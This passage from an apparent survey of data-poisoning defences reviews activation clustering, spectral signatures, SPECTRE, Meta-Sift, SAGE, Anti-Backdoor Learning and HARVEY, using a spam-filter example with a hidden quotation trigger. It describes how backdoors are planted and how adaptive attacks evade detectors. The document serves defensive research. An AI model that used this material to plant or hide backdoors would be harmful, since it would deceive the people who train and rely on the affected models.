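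Suppose 200 spam messages with the Pascal quotation and a ham label form one cluster. The clean filter in the Pascal experiment let through about a quarter of such spam. If the company's retrained filter does the same, it classifies 50 of the messages as ham (*l*) and 150 as spam (*p*), and the ratio of 0.33 identifies the cluster as poisoned. The 500 harmless letters with the quotation would pass this test, because it only detects poison with the wrong label.

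With 10% of the MNIST digits poisoned, clustering the network's internal features put 99.97% of samples in the right cluster, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticker, or on film reviews, where it was the made-up closing signature "-travelerthehorse". The retraining test also clearly separated poisoned classes, with ratios of at most 0.13, from clean ones, with ratios of at least 3.5.

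The two tests that needed less computation were less reliable. One clean class of digits split 70 to 30, while the poison in a class of warning signs made up 29% of that class, leaving almost no margin for a size limit to separate the two. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poison.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a class with several natural groups would mislead k-means. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clustering still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. They reason that the network never had to learn to tell a 7 from an 8 once the two digits shared a label, but did have to distinguish ordinary 4s from the merged class.

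### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector from every sample's features and find the direction *v* along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each sample *x* then gets an outlier score,

$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

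where R(x) is the sample's feature vector and R̄ is the class average. The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, removes one and a half times that many from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

In a small example with two features, the ham class contains eight honest messages, two at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned messages at (3, 4). The average of all ten is (0.6, 0.8), and the messages vary most along the line from the origin through (3, 4). Each message's score is its squared distance from the average along this line. The poisoned messages are 4 units away, so they score 16, while the honest messages score between 0.04 and 3.24. A defender who expects two poisoned messages removes the three with the highest scores, which are both poisoned messages and one of the honest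 messages at (0, −1).

This works because a group with a different average adds variance in the direction of the difference. If a share ε of a class is poisoned, the covariance matrix of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T},$$

where Σ_D and Σ_W describe the spread of the clean and poisoned samples, and Δ is the difference between their averages. In the example, ε is 0.2 and Δ has length 5, so the last term adds 4 to the variance along the line, compared with 0.4 from the honest messages.

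Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two groups, apart from at most a share ε of each, if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ bounds the standard deviation of both groups in every direction. When 10% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. When 1% is poisoned, they must be 24.5σ apart, so the guarantee is hardest to meet when the poison is rare.

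Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 images from another class, each marked with a coloured pixel or a small shape and given the target class's label. In the main results, the method usually left at most ten of these images in the training set, but in the worst case it left 57 of 250. Retrained networks misclassified triggered images at a rate within about one percentage point of that of networks trained on clean data. The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. It worked on a mixed class in which cats and dogs shared the label "pets".

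### Whitening the features first

The direction of greatest variation may not separate the poisoned messages from the honest ones. In a second example, the eight honest messages lie at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), two at each point, and both poisoned messages lie at (0, 5). The features vary most from left to right, and the poisoned messages are exactly average in that direction, so they score 0 while every honest message scores 100. Removing the three highest-scoring messages therefore removes only honest ones and raises the poisoned share from 20% to 29%.

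*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, the defender divides the first feature by 10, which moves the honest messages to (±1, ±1) and leaves the poisoned ones at (0, 5). The greatest variation is now vertical, so the poisoned messages score 16 and the honest ones at most 4.

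To do this, the defender has to know how clean data vary, but the only data available contain the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimates, which a minority of false samples can shift only a little. If the defender instead rescaled the ten messages by their overall spread, including the poison, both directions would have the same variance and neither would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) generalizes this argument by constructing cases in which SPECTRE's guarantee holds but filtering without whitening, or with ordinary whitening, fails to reduce the share of poison.

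Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever one of their benchmark attacks had succeeded, even where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned samples. SPECTRE did far worse in later tests by Khaddaj and colleagues.

### Unknown numbers and natural groups

The 2019 review that defined the embedded scenario raises several objections to the two earlier methods. Spectral signatures require an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, which a defender doesn't know in practice. The defender can't work out this limit from test accuracy, because the attacker may have poisoned the test set too.

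The review also notes that Tran and colleagues don't report how many clean images their method discards. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, their published algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely drops because each class still has thousands of images, but removing 375 messages from a class of 400 would leave only 25.

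The review expresses doubt that activation clustering's success with merged digits would carry over to more complex data. If a class has several natural groups, k-means may separate those groups instead of isolating the poison. Compressing the activations could also discard the trigger's signal if that signal lies in directions with little variation.

The reviewers tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 aeroplane images labelled "bird", using a barely visible change to one pixel as the trigger. They set spectral signatures to flag half of all clean images, but it caught only 44% to 67% of the poison, and in three of six tests it did worse than flagging images at random. They helped activation clustering by specifying which class was poisoned and which cluster to remove. It caught 62% to 85% of the poison but also discarded between a third and more than half of the clean bird images.

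The reviewers' own detector caught at least 96% of poisoned images and flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean ones. It uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose the number of clusters in each class, which avoids forcing a two-way split. It then blurs every image slightly and removes clusters in which blurring often changes the network's prediction, so it depends on a trigger that blurring weakens. The reviewers also set the removal threshold after seeing a clear gap between poisoned and clean clusters, which may not exist in other data.

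### Attacks that remove the separation

Both teams were optimistic in 2018 that attackers would struggle to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who doesn't control the training to get around their defence. Tran and colleagues argued that an undetectable attack would have to prevent the network from developing a spectral signature.

Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported an attack whose poisoned images lie close to clean images of the target class in the network's features, leaving little separation to detect. The paper tested spectral signatures on 100 such images, allowing the method to flag 15% of the class. Flagging at random would have caught about 15 of them. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none, even when given the poisoned class. For one pair, it found almost half. Doing worse than chance would make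 sense if the poisoned images lay near the middle of the class, as in the second example above.

Qi and colleagues (2023) then directly attacked the assumption that poisoned and clean samples separate inside the network. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes Qi and colleagues' work as a set of adaptive attacks that reduce this separation and so weaken the detectors that rely on it. The attacks show that a network can learn a backdoor without keeping the poisoned samples in a distinct group, but not that every attacker can achieve this, and simpler attacks may still leave a clear trace.

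Pal and colleagues look for a different trace. They build on the observation that when all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by the same number, a network tends to keep its prediction if the image contains a trigger and to change it if the image is clean. But strong scaling can wash out the trigger, and a dark object in a clean image may stay recognizable. Their method therefore learns a mask that covers the part of the image where a trigger seems to act, and scales only the pixels there. It needs no clean samples and has a built-in threshold, whereas activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all require the defender to set one.

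They tested the method on one of Qi and colleagues' attacks, with 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned. Its AUC was 0.90, and none of the four detectors they compared it with exceeded 0.46. Those four did not include activation clustering, spectral signatures or SPECTRE. The method flagged about 90% of the poisoned images and 12% of the clean ones. In a training set of 50,000, that would be roughly 136 poisoned images and 6,000 clean ones.

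Pal and colleagues also tested the method on 200 classes of ImageNet, where it found 93.5% of the poisoned images. But after they removed the flagged images and retrained the network, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues avoid the question of separation by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They make this precise by defining *g*(*k*) as the network's average output on samples with a feature when exactly *k* training samples contain it. The output is the margin by which the network prefers the sample's label. The strength of the feature is then

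$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

If the filter's average margin on letters with the Pascal quotation is 1.0 after training on 20 such letters and 1.2 after training on 21, the quotation has a strength of 0.2 at *k* = 20.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how much each training sample affects the network's output on every other sample. Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each sample, they then fit a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts a network's output on that sample from which samples the network was trained on. The model's weights show how much each training sample contributes to the output. Samples that share a trigger have large weights in one another's datamodels, so the method looks for the group with the largest total of mutual weights, after correcting for samples that have large effects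 in general.

The guarantee applies when the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by more than

$$2pC\sqrt{r}\,n^{1/4},$$

where *n* is the number of training samples, *p* the number with the trigger, *r* a bound on the datamodels' mean squared error, and C a constant. The group with the largest total then consists of exactly the samples that contain the trigger. With 750 poisoned samples among 50,000, the required lead is about 22,000 × C√r. The theorem leaves C unspecified, but unless it is tiny, the datamodels have to be extremely accurate.

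The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows *p* and can find the best group exactly, which is computationally intractable in general. In practice, Khaddaj and colleagues try several group sizes, run 1,000 approximate searches for each, give high scores to the samples that appear most often in the results, and normally remove the top 10%. The theorem doesn't cover this approximation, so it has to be tested experimentally.

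The table covers five of the eight tests on CIFAR-10. It gives the share of triggered validation images that the network classified correctly after each defence. A network without a working backdoor would score about 85%. Inverse self-paced learning, a method by Jin and colleagues, assumes that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack and share of training set poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
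|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 13% | 13% | Not reported | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 81% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 42% | 51% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label without adversarial changes, 10% | 52% | 57% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE hardly helped against attacks that used wrong labels, although activation clustering had seemed almost perfect against this kind of attack. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 2,500 images, 5% of the training set, while Tran and colleagues had added at most 500. Khaddaj and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, with settings that may not have been the best for each. Even so, a defender can't count on the original results carrying over to a new attack.

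The strongest-feature detector was the only one that worked in all eight tests, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them. The detector lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It also relied on training 100,000 networks, which would be infeasible for most companies.

In one test the method worked only after Khaddaj and colleagues adjusted it. With 5% of the data poisoned, each random half contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, and the estimated strength of the trigger was a poor guide to which samples contained it (an AUC of 61%). They raised the AUC to 99% by training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half. They also removed 20% of the samples because they knew this test had more poison. The company would not know to make either adjustment.

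### Recent evidence

In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that filters based on activations or spectral signatures work against many attacks that use wrong labels or a visible patch. But they find that many classical cleaning tools perform poorly when the trigger varies between inputs or the backdoor comes from a pre-trained model.

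A defence's settings can matter as much as the method. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested spectral signatures on networks that summarise computer programs. They used three kinds of trigger, from a fixed piece of code to changes adapted to each program, and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time. For each attack, they tried 28 versions of the defence, varying the number of directions, the network that supplied the features, and the share of samples removed.

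In six of the nine attacks, the usual settings were not the best, and the best settings lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 percentage points on average. Against randomly generated code at a 5% poisoning rate, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while better ones reduced it to 4.3%. Poor settings may therefore explain some of the disappointing results for spectral signatures.

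But the company would have trouble finding the good versions. No single version was best against every attack, and Le and colleagues identified the best ones by retraining the network and measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. They also found that the best settings follow different patterns at low and high poisoning rates. But they tell low rates from high ones by comparing performance on an original test set and a poisoned one, and the company has no such pair.

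The share of poison removed was a poor substitute for the attack success rate because the two correlated only weakly. One likely reason is that a small amount of leftover poison is enough for an attack to succeed. If 10% of the data are poisoned and a detector removes 90% of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data are still poisoned, and every attack in the study succeeded at that rate.

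## Picking out a clean subset to support other defences

Even a little leftover poison can be enough for an attack. Instead of trying to find all of it, the company could pick out a few hundred messages that are almost certainly clean and give them to a defence that needs a base set, without judging the rest of the archive. Zeng and colleagues call the task of picking out such a subset the data-sifting problem.

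Sifting and cleaning tolerate different mistakes. Suppose 500 of the company's 50,000 messages are poisoned. To clean the archive, the company has to judge every message, and any poison it misses stays in the training set. To build a base set of 500 messages (1% of the archive), it can skip any message that looks doubtful, and it loses nothing by rejecting 49,000 clean ones. But the base set must be almost entirely free of poison. A random choice would already be about 99% clean, and the five or so poisoned messages in it could be enough to disable a defence that relies on the set.

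Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Transfer Learning* that picking out a few clean samples should also be easier than finding all the poison, because poison can take many forms, some unknown to the defender, while clean samples are more stable and uniform.

### Five automatic methods

With any method that ranks samples by how suspicious they look, a defender can treat the least suspicious ones as clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five such methods, none of which needs clean data, on CIFAR-10. Each method chose 100 images from every class. The table gives the share of clean images among the 100 chosen from the class under attack.

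| Images the method prefers | Cats labelled "dog" | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Closest to the average image of the class | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Closest to an image reconstructed from the trained network as typical of the class | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% |
| Lowest score from spectral signatures | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
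| Highest loss early in training | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% |
| Least suspicious by their influence on the training loss | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

Every method did worse than a random choice against at least one attack. The defender did worst when using the reconstructed images, choosing 100 poisoned images out of 100 against Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger pushes a network strongly towards the target class. A network trained on the poison probably learns the trigger as the most typical feature of that class, so the reconstructed image would contain it.

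Even the best result in the table, 94%, left six poisoned images among 100. In a wider test with twelve attacks, only one of the sixty results was a completely clean set. The most successful method also varied by attack, and an embedded defender doesn't know which attack to prepare for.

### Human inspectors

Zeng and colleagues then tested human inspection. They recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and prepared sixteen sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoning 100 images in each set with a different attack. Three inspectors checked each set, and no inspector saw more than one. They had to decide whether each image was clean and matched its label.

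The inspectors missed about 8% of the images in which only the label was wrong. Against ten attacks that changed both the image and the label, they missed 11% of the poison on average. Against five attacks that changed only the image, they missed more than 86%. They also flagged 9% of the clean images, so against the image-only attacks they did little better than flagging a tenth of the images at random, which would miss 90% of the poison.

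If the company kept only the images that the inspectors passed, flipped labels would fall from 10% of the set to about 1%, but poisoned images with correct labels would fall only to about 9.5%. Asking for a smaller set wouldn't help, because the inspectors judged each image separately and didn't rank them. Even for attacks that change both image and label, about 1.3% of the accepted images would be poisoned, and 0.8% had been enough to make the backdoor remover I-BAU fail.

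CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which might explain some of the misses. Images from generative models may be even harder to inspect. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that unavoidable artifacts in such images make triggers harder to identify than in natural ones. Someone inspecting the mail archive would have no reason to object to a harmless letter that ends with a Pascal quotation.

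### How Meta-Sift works

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift looks for the way of splitting the data in two that makes a model trained on one part do worst on the other. Suppose a filter trained only on correctly labelled mail gives a business letter a 5% chance of being spam. If that letter is labelled spam, its loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3. The filter might give an ordinary spam message it hasn't seen a 95% chance, for a loss of about 0.05. Holding out the mislabelled letters therefore produces a much higher loss than holding out ordinary spam.

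If B is the part used for training, the method seeks

$$\max_B \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta^*(B), z), \qquad \theta^*(B) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z),$$

where L is the loss on a sample *z* and θ\*(B) is the model trained on B. Trying every split would require as many retrainings as testing every group of messages with RONI, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

1. Give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one part or the other.
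2. Let a small network with 100 nodes calculate each weight from the sample's loss, which avoids having to learn 50,000 separate weights.
3. Train a classifier on all the data once, with every weight set to 1.
4. Go through the data a second time in batches. For each batch, make a trial update of the classifier, adjust the weighting network so that samples with low weights have a high loss, and then update the classifier using the new weights.
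5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random seeds, normally five times. Each run produces a classifier and a weighting network, which together form a "Sifter".
6. Give each Sifter a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image, and average the weights.
7. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

The highest loss alone doesn't show which part is clean, because a model trained on poison may also do badly on clean data. Meta-Sift assumes that clean samples are the majority in every class, so the larger part should be the clean one. Starting with all the weights at 1 and stopping after one round of adjustments keeps most samples in the training part. The method also assumes that poison differs enough from clean data to give a model trained on clean data a high loss.

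### Purity, size and cost

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in all three runs against each of the twelve attacks. It did equally well on traffic signs, photographs of celebrities and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results held when Zeng and colleagues varied the poison from 1% to 40% of the target class.

Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds on a graphics card to sift CIFAR-10. Three of the five other methods took between 5,400 and 25,000 seconds because they first train a network fully, while the other two took 10 and 210 seconds. However, Meta-Sift uses a lot of memory because it needs several copies of the data and several Sifters.

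Zeng and colleagues also gave the chosen images to the defences that had failed with contaminated base sets. The table shows the results against BadNets.

| Defence and measure | Known clean base set | Random choice from poisoned data | Chosen by Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poison caught | 89.3% | 44.9% | 88.5% |
| MNTD: AUC | 99.2% | 47.3% | 99.5% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate (lower is better) | 18.8% | 62.7% | 16.4% |
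| I-BAU: attack success rate (lower is better) | 12.6% | 96.6% | 10.7% |

The sifted images worked about as well as images known to be clean, and slightly better in three cases. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Meta-Sift picks especially typical images, which help Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct the trigger more accurately. They don't explain why the frequency detector did worse here with a clean base set than in its earlier test, where it caught 99.95% of the poison.

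The selected subset stays clean only while it is small. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, five Sifters could select about 5,200 images before including a poisoned one, compared with 1,550 for a single Sifter. Against Narcissus on traffic signs, selection stayed highly precise up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues consider a subset of this size large enough for most defences that need a base set, but too small to train a good model on directly.

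Han and colleagues showed that a method can be good at picking out clean samples but poor at finding poisoned ones. They discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest out of 50,000, which removed on average between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned images. Meta-Sift wasn't designed for this. Its lowest-ranked images probably include many that are clean but unusual, and leaving those out of a base set does no harm.

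The company would have trouble using Meta-Sift on its mail, because the method depends heavily on the random changes in step 6. Without them, it could choose only 280 clean images in the BadNets test. There is no obvious way to crop or rotate an email, and Zeng and colleagues leave data other than images to future work.

### Attacks designed to get past Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, assuming an attacker who knows the method and has the whole training set. The first breaks the assumption that poison is a minority. When half of a class was poisoned, between 12% and 32% of the images Meta-Sift chose from it were poisoned, depending on the type of poison. They call this attack impractical because an attacker would need to control about 200 million image-text pairs to poison half of CLIP's training data. But the minority assumption applies to each class separately,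 and a spammer might be able to fill half of one folder.

In the second attack, the attacker adds noise to the poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data has almost no loss on them. The noise reduced their average loss from 5.1 to 0.0015, which should have led Meta-Sift to classify them as clean. In the third attack, the noise is designed to make Sifters trained by the attacker give the poisoned images high weights. When Zeng and colleagues ran those same Sifters again, the Sifters selected only poisoned images from the target class. But the defender's new Sifters, trained on the altered data, selected 1,000 clean images under each attack.

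These tests are less reassuring for clean-label poison. The added noise cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to between 6% and 10%, so Meta-Sift was sifting poison that rarely worked. BadNets still succeeded about 90% of the time with either kind of noise, so excluding it was a better test. Zeng and colleagues argue that attackers will find it hard to optimize against a method that retrains on whatever they submit, but they leave open whether someone could design a successful attack.

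The 500 letters with the Pascal quotation might not need any such design. A filter trained on the rest of the ham would probably classify them correctly, so they would have a low loss and could receive high weights. The clean-label attacks that Meta-Sift resisted altered pixels across the whole image, while these letters are ordinary apart from one sentence. If half the archive is ham and Meta-Sift can't distinguish the letters from other ham, a base set with 250 ham messages would contain about five of the letters.

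### Choosing a few seeds by a stricter standard

Zhang and colleagues developed a different sifting method for people who retrain only the last layers of a network that someone else has trained, usually because they lack computing power. Poisoned samples are harder to detect in this case because the fixed layers give them features similar to those of clean samples. Activation clustering, for example, caught 72% of BadNets images but none from an attack that blends a faint trigger into the whole image.

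Their method chooses only 1% of each class, using two rules. The majority rule keeps a sample if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class in each of several network layers. The consistency rule then ranks the samples that pass by how many of their nearest neighbours share their class and remain neighbours from layer to layer. A poisoned image may sit among clean ones in one layer, but to be chosen it would have to do so in every layer checked.

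Zhang and colleagues tested these rules in 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned. The chosen samples were entirely clean in 212 of them. Most of the 13 exceptions came from a set of house-number photographs, which often show neighbouring digits as well. The researchers report that the rules consistently outperformed existing methods, including Meta-Sift. However, the owner of a real dataset couldn't tell whether the chosen samples were all clean.

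The samples then serve as seeds for a larger set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data together with copies of the seeds that have deliberately wrong labels. This makes the model fit clean samples poorly, while it still fits the poison. The samples with the highest loss are then likely to be clean. The defender adds them to the seeds and repeats the process until the set reaches 10% of the data. Like Meta-Sift, the method fails if poison forms the majority of a class.

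### Using verified poison as well as verified clean data

SAGE, the defence by Han and colleagues, uses an expert's judgement instead of automatic sifting, so it falls outside the embedded scenario, but it needs very little verified data. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images from the suspect training data: two clean images from each of the ten classes, plus two poisoned images. Han and colleagues include the poisoned images to show where the attack is, because clean images show only what normal data look like.

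So few images can't support the training of a classifier. SAGE instead trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to give images of the same class similar features. It then scores each suspect image by its similarity to the verified ones:

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the suspect image and verified image *j*, *g* is 1 if image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes the suspect image if its score is at least 0.5.

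Suppose both verified poisons are pictures of dogs, and a suspect dog picture has a similarity of 0.9 to each of them, 0.8 to the two clean dogs and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. With τ = 13, its score is 0.79 and SAGE removes it. The article gives τ as about 13 in one test and 3.5 in another that appears to use the same design. With τ = 3.5, the score would be 0.40 and the picture would stay.

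This calculation depends on having clean dogs in the verified set. Without them, an ordinary dog picture would resemble the poisoned dogs far more than any verified image and would score above 0.99. That would explain why SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues chose the verified set without regard to class, compared with about 200 when every class was equally represented.

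In the main tests on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Against three targeted clean-label attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials, and SAGE reduced this to at most 5%. Applying SAGE to all the images took four minutes, after half an hour of training.

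SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from around 90% to 13% for Narcissus and to between 27% and 46% for the other three. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only half of the poison but reduced the success rate of a targeted attack from 30% to 10%, or from six successes in 20 trials to two.

An attacker could also make the poisoned images less alike, so that two verified examples reveal little about the rest. This might weaken each image's effect on the model. Han and colleagues discuss the possibility but haven't tested it.

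### Whether anyone can verify clean-label poison

Assembling the verified set takes more work than its size suggests. If 1% of the images are poisoned, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, an expert inspecting images at random would have to check about 200 on average to find two poisoned ones, and about 470 to have a 95% chance of finding two. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average would be 2,000. SAGE can't help a defender who doesn't yet have an example of the attack, because every *g* and every score would be 0 and it would remove nothing.

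Ordinary inspection is also far too unreliable to supply the examples. Inspectors in the human study caught less than 14% of clean-label poison and flagged 9% of clean images. If inspectors with those error rates checked a data set with 1% poison, only about one in 65 of the images they flagged would be poisoned. The two "verified poisons" would almost certainly be clean, and SAGE would remove images that resemble them.

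Han and colleagues acknowledge that quick visual checks are not enough and assume careful forensic work on each image. They don't say how an expert would recognize a clean-label poison, and in their experiments they took the verified images from poison they had planted themselves. They also assume that everything verified as clean is clean. In the dog example, wrongly verifying one poisoned picture as clean would lower the suspect's score from 0.79 to 0.61, and two would lower it to just under 0.5, enough for the suspect to escape detection.

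Verification is more plausible if the expert has evidence from outside the sample. Han and colleagues mention incident response as a source of verified examples, and poison forensics after an attack could supply the first poisoned ones. If a supplier confirms writing a letter with the Pascal quotation, the company has a verified clean message, but if the supplier denies it, the company has good reason to treat the message as poisoned. SAGE would still need a way to measure similarity between emails, since Han and colleagues tested it only on images.

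## Training on contaminated data while limiting the effect of poison

SAGE needs an expert who can recognise poison, and the detectors that don't need one miss some of it. The company could instead train on the archive as it is and try to prevent the poison from taking effect. It can separate suspicious samples while a network learns, limit how much any one sample changes the network, or split the archive among many filters and combine their votes.

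### Unlearning what the network learns too quickly

A backdoor is easy to learn because one pattern always goes with one label. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks separately, each time poisoning a tenth of CIFAR-10 and tracking the training loss. The average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine cases. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the data.

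Deleting the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs isn't enough. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits until after epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore widens the gap first, then uses the suspects to undo the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train on all the data, but whenever a sample's loss falls below 0.5, push it back up.
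2. Isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, train normally on the other 99% while increasing the loss on the isolated 1%.

In step 1, the network minimizes

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell,$$

where ℓ is the sample's loss and γ is the limit of 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the sample's label a probability of about 61%. The limit keeps clean samples from settling at a very low loss, while poisoned samples tend to slip below it because their loss falls so fast. Without the limit, the isolated set contained too many clean images.

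Isolating a few poisoned samples can be enough because the network learns the same link from every poisoned sample. If the company trained a neural network on its 50,000 messages, step 2 would isolate 500. If most of those were spam with the Pascal quotation and a ham label, step 3 would train the network not to treat the quotation as a sign of ham, which would also counteract the copies left in the other 99%. In a test with BadNets, Li, Koren and colleagues isolated 20% of the images, discarded them and retrained from scratch, and the attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time. With unlearning, the rate was 3.0%.

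Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. Some of the improvement may come from randomly cropping, flipping and partly covering the training images. Li, Koren and colleagues made these changes for every defence but not for the undefended networks, because they weaken backdoors.

Three attacks still succeeded more than 15% of the time: Blend (16%), Dynamic (18%) and Composite (30%). Dynamic varies its trigger from image to image, and Blend lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Li, Koren and colleagues suspect that Blend's trigger is hard to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns. Blend also succeeded 21% to 25% of the time on the two other data sets they tested. When they poisoned 70% of CIFAR-10, Blend and Dynamic succeeded more than 60% of the time,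 though the researchers say nobody should train on data that heavily poisoned.

Rare poison could be a bigger problem for the company. If only 50 of its messages are poisoned, at least 450 of the 500 it isolates are clean, and step 3 trains the network to get them wrong. These would be the messages the network learned fastest, perhaps standard invoices. On three image sets without any poison, the method reduced accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, but accuracy on one kind of mail could fall by more than the average.

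### Replacing the fixed cut-off

Several later methods are meant to avoid a fixed 1%. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists one that adjusts the division between clean and poisoned samples during training and another that uses a causal model to separate the trigger from the true class. A third method, from *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023), reduces the number of clean samples in the isolated set step by step.

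Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that no fixed threshold can split the data precisely, because some clean samples have as low a loss as the poisoned ones. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a network that knows the backdoor and little else, then uses it to find the poison. It scores each sample by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1 - p),$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives the sample's label and C is a constant. The score can't exceed C, so C/2 is a natural place to divide low scores from high ones. HARVEY works as follows:

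1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs, and treat the half of the data with the lowest scores as suspect.
2. Train a new network on the suspects and make it unlearn the rest. Split the whole data set again with this network, and use the lower-scoring half of the new suspects for the next round.
3. After the last round, return to the network from the first round and use it to pick out clean samples that are still among the suspects.
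4. Discard the remaining suspects and train the final model on everything else.

Step 3 is necessary because the last network is so specialised that it treats most clean samples of the target class as poison. The network from the first round still retains enough information about ordinary images to separate those samples from poison.

Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% in the worst case, across six attacks and several data sets and network designs. None of the four other defences they tested that need no clean data, including Anti-Backdoor Learning, stopped every attack. HARVEY's result is better than Wang and Luan's verdict on training-time defences would suggest, but five of the six attacks poisoned 10% of the data. If 50 of the company's 50,000 messages were poisoned, even a first set of 25,000 suspects containing all 50 would be 99.8% clean.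 A network trained on that set might learn to recognise easy mail instead of the backdoor.

### Learning features before labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, try to prevent the network from forming the backdoor in the first place. In ordinary training, the labels shape the network's internal features, so images with the same trigger and target label end up close together. Decoupled training learns the features before it uses any labels:

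1. Remove all labels, and train the feature layers to recognise differently distorted copies of the same image as similar.
2. Freeze these layers and train the final layers on all the labelled data. Then keep the labels of the half of the data with the lowest loss.
3. Remove the labels from the other half but keep the images, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

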